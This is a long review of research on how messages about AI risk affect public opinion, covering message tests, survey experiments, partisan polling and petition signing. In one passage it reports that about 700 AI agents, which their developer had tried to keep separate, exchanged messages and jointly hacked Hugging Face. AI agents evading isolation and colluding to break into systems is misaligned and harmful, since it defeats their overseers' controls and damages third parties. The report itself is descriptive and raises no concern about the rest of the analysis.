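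Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these mechanisms from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms apply to AI. Their evidence about AI includes Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement about the risk. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them from almost nothing. These patterns are suggestive, but searches largely follow the news, and a death that reporters cover for weeks is hard to compare with a one-sentence statement.

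### What best-worst choices measure

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the best and worst of four randomly chosen messages each time. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

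Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, and its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme.

Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, and divide by the number of times they saw it:

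score = (best picks − worst picks) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test. If people picked one as best 1,400 times and as worst 350 times, its score would be 0.3. If people chose at random, every message would score near 0.

MaxDiff suits a subject where people largely agree. When 86% of people support a rule, ordinary ratings of the arguments for it may all be high, so MaxDiff makes people choose between them. But the scores are only relative. Every best pick comes with a worst pick, so the average across all messages is always about 0, and some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive.

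Suppose a message about jobs would persuade an extra 6% of people to sign a petition. A message about extinction might persuade an extra 5%, or it might put people off and reduce signing by 2%. The jobs message would probably do better in either case, but a campaigner who led with extinction would gain almost as many signatures in the first case and lose signatures in the second. An experiment needs a control group that sees no message to tell these cases apart.

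MaxDiff also can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. A man who already fears for his job may pick the message about jobs because he agrees with it. An unfamiliar argument that he doesn't pick might change his views more. People are also poor judges of how messages work, as ten Hoor and colleagues' study of health booklets showed.

Averages are a particular problem for a study of mobilisation, because a protest movement needs only a small number of committed people. A message that 30% of people pick as best and 30% pick as worst gets the same score as one that nobody picks, but it might recruit far more activists. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe also complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

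With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down a theme's average. Mental health scored low mainly because of a message that began "AI was a good therapist". Without it, the theme would have scored about 0. The results also depend on which themes were tested. In the Clearer Thinking survey, participants rated 16 concerns one at a time, and the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which was a theme in the MaxDiff test. Children's access to inappropriate content was among the 16 but not in the top three. Clearer Thinking recruited only 403 people, through an online platform, so its ranking is rough as well.

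The theory that reminders of death make people reject a message doesn't fit the middle of the MaxDiff ranking very well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above both inequality and mental health, although weapons bring mass death to mind and the other two are everyday problems. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that tense world events raised the weapons theme's score. Or people may reject extinction messages because they find them vague or implausible, and have no trouble thinking about a catastrophe they can picture.

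### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics instead say that extinction warnings are so effective that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract people in this way in the three University of Zurich experiments.

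Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

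The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted *p*-values are corrected for the risk of chance findings across the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
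| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
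| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 6% to 7% of the width of the five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on views of present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging from the published *p*-values, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales.

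This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the critics' real worry, because people can rate every danger as serious in a survey, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only a few bills. Extinction could displace other subjects in the news and in legislation without changing what the public thinks of them.

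The results are also evidence against the idea that people shut out extinction warnings, since a few headlines raised perceived risk. Attendees at the Harvard talk also became more confident in their estimates, with average confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates of the risk tended to gain confidence as well. People defending themselves against an unwelcome thought would probably not react that way, though this audience had chosen to attend.

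Hoes and Gilardi do support Trippenbach and colleagues on one point. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and less likely to. Yet they rated the impact of both as about the same if they occurred, even though human extinction would be worse than biased software. Many participants may not have taken the question literally, or may not have pictured extinction happening to them.

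### Making a catastrophe concrete

Comparisons between extinction and everyday harm usually change two things at once. Messages about everyday harm tend to be concrete, with a victim and a place, while messages about extinction tend to be abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves blame the poor score for existential risk on its being "diffuse" and long-term. A campaigner could separate the two by writing messages like these:

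| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday harm** | AI may displace a large share of office workers. | A bookkeeper trains the software that replaces her. |
| **Catastrophe** | AI could end human civilisation. | A man dies from a nerve agent that an AI system designed. |

The experiment with 1,794 readers that compared stories of individual victims with statistics came close to testing whether extinction or everyday harm is more persuasive. Its stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. The first three were everyday harms that had already happened, while the chemical weapons story was invented. Yet readers found the invented story, about a single victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the most compelling. They did not need the danger to be familiar or real if they could picture someone suffering from it. However, one death from a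 nerve agent is far from human extinction, and the experiment measured concern, not support for any rule.

Focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest that a real event can have the same effect. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these tests, people turn a dial while listening to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first round used the warnings from company leaders that left conservatives unconvinced. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

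OpenAI had tried to keep its agents separate, but they managed to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in hacking Hugging Face, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). During a six-day investigation at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reconstructed what the agents had done.

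Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", saying that people who might have dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering now found it plausible. Listeners also don't have to trust a chief executive, who has a stake in the issue, to believe that the break-in happened.

Small groups without random assignment can't establish that the account caused the change. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also began to acknowledge that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may by itself have made sceptics less resistant. Focus group participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can sway the rest.

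If the effect is real, evidence on extinction messages may become outdated quickly. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, and Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs in 2025. Campaigners had no comparable case to describe then, so a warning about AI agents escaping control was more abstract than it is now.

Some communications researchers give nearly the opposite advice. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and adding that it isn't conscious, to make existential fears less prominent. Advocates can then explain how biased data harms poor and minority communities. In interviews and focus groups, the definition seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might take over. But most arguments for extinction risk don't depend on AI being conscious, and reassuring people about a takeover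 could make them less willing to delay a release.

The FrameWorks Institute's published results do not show whether framing changed support for restrictions. The institute surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, and its policy questions included one about halting existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent assessment was complete, which is very close to a deployment restriction. But the reported effects are on people's understanding of AI. For example, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5% among people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. Better understanding of bias may well lead to support for rules, but these tests don't show that it does, and most of the fieldwork took place before the public had heard much about extinction risk from AI.

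### Different fears, different rules

Even if everyday harms mobilise more people, those people may ask for rules that would not prevent a catastrophe. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 poll of 6,594 people, 58% thought helping workers who lose their jobs to AI was more important than encouraging companies to innovate, even if that help limited the companies' profits. When asked how to protect people from job losses, 54% wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs. When asked who should pay, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, which would not restrict the systems those companies could release.

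These questions did not include testing or a delay as possible answers, so worried workers might support those too. Blue Rose also tested an advertisement promising guaranteed jobs, but it measured support for Democratic candidates, which is weak evidence about support for AI rules. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, objects that the advertisement's claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years has no credible basis.

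How far a fear helps depends on which rule it most naturally supports:

| Fear | Rule it most directly supports | Would the rule keep a catastrophic system off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Job guarantees, or a tax on AI profits | No |
| A chatbot harming a child | Age limits, or tests of how chatbots treat children | Only if the tests also cover other dangers |
| AI agents breaking into networks | Tests of hacking ability before release | Yes, for systems that fail the tests |
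| Human extinction | A licence, a pause or a ban | Yes, if governments can enforce it |

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over a narrow harm can produce broad rules. For example, a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to required testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once inspectors and audits exist, a government can also use them to address rarer and larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a single agenda.

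They also say that none of this would happen automatically. A campaign about children could end with age limits and parental controls, which would satisfy the public without giving the government the power to inspect a powerful model. The details of the law would matter a great deal, because a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether the same model can help design a pathogen, and a rule about products for children won't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

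The answer therefore depends on how many people a message moves to act and how much of their effort goes towards rules that would help. In an invented example, a campaign about children moves 9% of its audience to act, and a third of them push for general safety testing. A campaign about extinction moves only 4%, but three-quarters of them push for such testing. Each campaign then gets 3% of its audience to push for testing. MaxDiff is a rough guide to how many people a message moves, but nobody has measured where their effort goes.

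People may not need to fear catastrophe to support moderate rules. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, including government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency off switch. An advocate who wants only those policies has little reason to argue about extinction. A pause has much less support, and Roniger's frightening article about catastrophe raised support for one more than her hopeful article did. This hints that people need to fear something very large before they support the strictest rules, but she did not test an article about everyday harm for comparison.

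Data from Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment may partly answer this question. They randomly assigned people to read about extinction or present harms, then asked about support for AI governance and policies. Their article reports only how people rated the dangers and benefits, but their data are in a public archive, so other researchers could check which headlines raised support for rules.

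## Whether party identity changes the reaction

People who fear the same danger may want different rules, and in American politics those differences often follow party lines. So far, AI has divided Democrats and Republicans less than most issues have. If that divide grows, a warning that persuades one party's voters could have no effect on the other's.

### Party cues and aversion to the remedy

Few voters have read a bill about AI, but many know whether they like the politicians behind it. People use party cues, which are information about where a party or its leaders stand, to form opinions. A Republican who hears that President Trump opposes a licensing rule may oppose it too, because they trust his judgement or want to side with their party. The same news could make a Democrat like the rule more.

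Party can also matter when no leader has taken a position. Someone who dislikes a remedy has a motive to doubt the danger, since admitting the danger would strengthen the case for the remedy. Psychologists call this solution aversion. For example, a person who thinks federal agencies do more harm than good may find an article about rogue AI less convincing if it ends by calling for a new agency rather than for companies to pay for any damage. In a milder form, the person believes the article but opposes the agency.

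Suppose a Republican reads a frightening article that recommends a new federal agency. The two explanations predict different reactions when something changes:

| Change | If people follow party cues | If people resist a remedy they dislike |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican leader endorses the agency | Support for the agency rises | Little change |
| The article recommends company liability instead, and neither party has taken a position on it | Little change | Belief in the danger rises |
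| A Republican leader calls the danger a hoax | Belief in the danger falls | Little change |

Polls can rarely separate the effect of party cues from voters' aversion to the proposed remedy, because Republican leaders tend to oppose the remedies that Republican voters already dislike. A campaigner should recruit respected Republicans before the party takes a side if cues matter most, but look for a remedy that Republicans like if aversion matters most.

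*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, on immigration and oil drilling. When the parties were sharply polarised, party endorsements influenced people more and the substance of the arguments influenced them less, yet people became more confident in their opinions. A frightening article about AI relies mostly on its substance, so it would probably be less persuasive if AI became a strongly partisan issue.

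### How partisan AI is now

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties held this view, despite the 24-point gap between them. The question was also awkward for Republicans, because they were judging Trump's government.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Respondents were also most likely to say the two would have done about the same on AI, with 22% in each party giving that answer,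 compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, concluded that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach. But most Democrats already preferred Harris on AI, so the issue was still partisan, though less so than the others.

The size and even the direction of the party gap depend on the question. In a March poll by Napolitan News Service (2026), Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say limited regulation was riskier than strict regulation that might help China. The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* describes a May poll in which Trump voters were more supportive than Harris voters of vetting AI models before deployment. Democrats were the more cautious party in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*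 (2026) and in an October poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Napolitan News Service, March | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict regulation | 42% | 48% |
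| The Daily Signal, May | AI models should undergo vetting before deployment | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) |
| Fox News, May | Protecting the public interest should come first | 83% | 77% |
| Navigator Research, October | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

The White House was drafting an executive order on vetting at the time of the May poll, so Trump voters may have been taking their cue from the White House. They may also have supported vetting on its merits, perhaps for national security reasons.

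Voters have not settled on which party handles AI better. In April, Fox News (2026) found 51% favoring the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican edge in a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. At the end of the month, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In that poll, 29% of voters saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, compared with 10% on the economy.

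### Equal concern, different trust

Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in June 2025, after concern had fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats since 2023. In Pew surveys reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

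Democrats have since become the more worried party in several polls. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. The danger that campaigners stress most is AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

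A reaction to Trump's return to office would explain part of this, since his administration has promoted AI. Opinions of AI companies shifted in the same way. The two parties viewed them about equally in 2024, but Democrats have since turned against them while Republicans have warmed to them (The Washington Times, 2026). But Trump's return can't explain all of it, because Democrats' concern in Pew's surveys had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

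Pew also found a wide partisan gap in trust. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans trust American regulators more than Democrats do but want less regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted government more wanted more restriction, but only when compared with people whose other attitudes were similar. Democrats and Republicans differ in many ways besides trust.

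People's trust in a regulator probably depends on whether their own party controls the White House. The Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden, which allowed Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) to test this in an experiment with 5,566 people. All participants saw the same scientific arguments, but each was randomly told that one of the two administrations had endorsed the spraying. Support for spraying was 26% lower when the endorsement came from the opposing party's administration.

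In that case the regulator was vouching for a product's safety. The result suggests that Democrats would feel less reassured about an AI model if Trump's officials had tested and approved it. Some might then want a stricter rule, such as a pause, while others might see little point in testing. Democrats could therefore resist a frightening article that recommends federal testing, even though they are usually more willing than Republicans to regulate.

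### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the remedy

After her experiment with frightening and hopeful articles, Roniger remarked that Republicans already saw a higher risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. This fits the milder form of aversion, in which people oppose the remedy even though they accept that the danger is real. It counts against the stronger form, in which people deny the danger because they dislike the remedy, since Republicans should then have rated the risk lower. However, she ran the experiment in 2023, when Republicans were the more worried party.

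The parties disagree more about international remedies than about domestic safeguards. In Fox News' May poll, they differed by only 6 points on protecting the public interest, but 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were still split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and keeping the lead was especially important to Trump's voters. Republicans may therefore resist the international remedies usually proposed in extinction warnings.

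Republicans seem less opposed to a federal AI agency than one might expect. In surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities of both parties favoured a new agency to monitor and regulate AI (Voice of the People, *Common Ground 2026*, 2026). Republican voters may dislike regulation in general more than they dislike particular rules.

Democratic and Republican politicians also agree more about AI's risks than about how to address them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and the parties did not differ significantly on whether to start regulating at once. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation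 to looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's own expertise in AI. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent those interested in AI.

Republican local officials shifted to majority support for AI regulation after ChatGPT's release, according to surveys of county, city and township officials with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years. A growing sense of danger may have caused the Republican shift, but the surveys can't separate its effect from everything else that happened that year.

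### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues identify four factors that can make an AI bill partisan: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. They traced these factors through four state AI laws.

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first presented it as a protection against racial bias, and other legislators objected. He then stressed transparency, dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In Illinois, legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. But two years later a small group of Republicans opposed a proposal to make some employers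 report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Two laws in Colorado show that the stricter rule isn't always the more partisan one. In 2021 a law requiring insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination passed on a party-line vote, after ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes. The next year some Republicans voted for a fairly strict deployment restriction, which paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the pause and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. If Republicans disliked regulation itself, the pause should have been the harder law to pass. Well-organised industry opposition seems to have mattered more, at least in these two cases.

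Jacobson and colleagues also warn of a "pseudo-consensus" on mild rules. Democrats may accept a disclosure requirement as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans may accept it to head them off. Both then tell pollsters that they support regulation, and the disagreement appears only when someone proposes a licensing requirement. Because the study covered only bills that became law, it could not show how often party conflict killed a bill.

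Disputes about jobs could also divide voters. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI, and sorted them into four groups by their beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat, expecting it to harm consumers and replace workers, preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these delaying policies might include bans on some automated systems, and that the more optimistic groups favoured retraining and education.

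These beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. The survey covered economic harm, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction would divide voters in the same way. It also measured beliefs at only one point in time. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project in which Magistro will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, because no existing dataset tracks these beliefs over time.

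### Why a small gap in polls can mislead

Two parties can start at nearly the same level of support and respond very differently to a message. Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

| | Support for a testing rule without the message | With the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 68% | 77% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 64% | 67% | +3 points |
| Everyone | 66% | 72% | +6 points |

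A pollster would find a gap of only 4 points between the parties and might conclude that they think alike. A campaigner who relied on the average effect would expect to gain 6 points among Republicans but would gain only 3. A message could also move both parties by 6 points even if they started 30 points apart.

In 2023, YouGov found that the shares of liberals and conservatives who worried that AI would end humanity differed by only 3 points. By 2026, after many warnings about AI, the difference was 17 points. The warnings may not have caused this, but the small gap in 2023 gave no sign that it would widen.

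Voters in both parties can also support restrictions at similar levels but for different reasons. One voter may want testing to protect workers and another to protect military secrets, so an article about job losses would increase only the first voter's support. A messenger can also be more persuasive to one party than the other. In the focus groups behind Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from company leaders convinced liberals more than conservatives.

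Experimenters can compare the parties' reactions directly by recording each participant's party before showing the message, but few experiments have enough participants to do this well. With 2,000 people split equally by party and between the message and control groups, the difference between the parties' reactions has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 6-point difference in the example could easily be due to chance.

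### Experiments that vary the party

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied which party endorses an AI rule and then measured support for it. Claims about how party cues affect support for AI restrictions are therefore inferences from research on other topics.

The AI experiment closest to this question, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), had some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. This design tests whether people discount bad news about their own side. Among the 1,477 participants who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, 41% supported stopping powerful AI systems immediately. Strict rules evidently had sizeable support among Republicans, but the experiment did not present the rule as either party's proposal.

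A newer trial, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. Participants reflected on one part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divided $100 among four organisations. The results may show how identity affects which of AI's consequences people care about, but this trial did not vary endorsements either.

Experiments on other policies suggest that party cues would affect support for AI restrictions. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, randomly varied the parties' positions on an invented trade agreement and found that negative cues reduced support. Most people know little about the details of either trade or AI, but voters have heard the parties argue about trade for decades.

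Cues can also change how people treat a source of information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling participants in a short message that the chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. If Republican politicians convinced their voters that AI companies and safety researchers sided with Democrats, accurate warnings from those sources might become less persuasive in the same way.

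A simple experiment could directly test whether party identity changes the reaction. Everyone would read the same frightening article and the same description of a licensing rule. They would then be randomly assigned to read that Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or both support the rule, or to read nothing about endorsements. A second version would replace the licence with company liability. The experimenter would also ask how serious the danger is, which could show whether people follow their leaders, resist the remedy or do both.

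### The cues of autumn 2026

Republican voters heard mixed signals from Trump about AI in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

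David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Dario Amodei's November plan for frontier AI laws as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). People who believe that Anthropic wants to hold back its rivals can still fear AI and support rules written by someone else, whereas those who believe the "hoax" remark have no reason to want any rule. Sacks's charge may also appeal to Democrats, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

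Other conservatives sent the opposite signal. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) had already described a split between Republican populists and the party's allies in the industry. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues recount in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by AI investor Marc Andreessen. The institute opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, so it has an interest in this result.

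Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, chatbots and data centres in the 2026 midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In March, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) had argued that candidates of either party could take up opposition to AI's harms. But ITIF complained that the progressive left had pinned its electoral hopes on a story about inflation, job losses and other disruption. If voters come to associate that story with Democrats, a warning about AI could become a party cue, and Republicans might discount it before considering the facts.

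Polls taken soon after the "hoax" remark show no collapse in Republican concern. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. In Navigator's poll three weeks later, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In June, 64% of Republicans had supported a formal review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*. Among all voters, the share wanting more regulation in Navigator's surveys had risen from 60% in December 2025 to 66%. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

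These polls can't rule out a smaller effect, because none of them reports Republicans' answers to the same question before and after the remark. And a poll of 1,000 voters includes only about 350 Republicans, so a change of less than about 7 points in their answers between two such polls could be chance.

Many Republicans may also not have received a clear cue from Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Asked what he prioritised in AI, 42% said innovation, 28% safety, and 30% were unsure. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but by September he was calling the danger a hoax. A bill that Trump clearly opposed would test Republicans' loyalty much better than these remarks did.

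## Whether concern leads to action and compliance

A Republican who ignores Trump's "hoax" remark and keeps worrying about AI may still do nothing about it. Most experiments on AI messages can't detect this because they measure only what people tell a researcher. But a legislator deciding whether to back a testing rule also wants to know how many people will write, give money or vote over it, and a regulator wants to know who will obey it.

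### A petition about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It randomly assigned about 3,300 of them to a control group and about 2,700 to each of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, the politician said that automation and AI would bring fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages while "tech tycoons" took the gains, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced speech, the politician said that things could go either way, and promised to do both.

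The pessimistic speech was therefore a fear appeal about unemployment that offered a rather vague response. After reading, people said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They then saw three Change.org petitions, whose texts mirrored the speeches, and said which one they would sign, if any. At the end of the survey, they got a link to their chosen petition so they could sign it.

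In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed these figures as follows:

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic speech's effect on opinion works out at about *d* = 0.14, the same as Tannenbaum and colleagues' average for fear appeals in the general population. Its effect on willingness to sign could plausibly range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The speech may have made a few more people willing to sign, but probably fewer than it persuaded.

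In this experiment, the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign petitions, but the pessimistic speech did not. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic one. Most of the people who lost interest in signing had expressed no clear view about AI and jobs beforehand. The paper's full title includes the phrase "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", so a campaigner who read only the title could wrongly conclude that warnings about AI discourage people from acting.

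Several things could explain why the pessimistic speech changed opinions without making more people willing to sign. Two-thirds of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so those prepared to act on that worry may not have needed a speech. The politician in the speech also promised to deal with the problem, which gave listeners less reason to do anything themselves. Finally, the pessimistic petition's only demands were a "fair and just transition" and policies that protect workers, and someone who was alarmed might not have seen how signing it would help.

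The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign in two groups, by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These groups probably overlap, since many people over 65 are retired. Retired people have little reason to fear for their own jobs, so they may have worried about other people's. However, Battiston and colleagues compared a dozen groups, so these two results could be due to chance.

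### From 1,000 people to 28 signatures

Across the whole experiment, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3%, signed one. That is roughly one in 15 of those who said they would. For every 1,000 people in the experiment, about 15 signed the balanced petition, 10 the pessimistic one and 3 the optimistic one.

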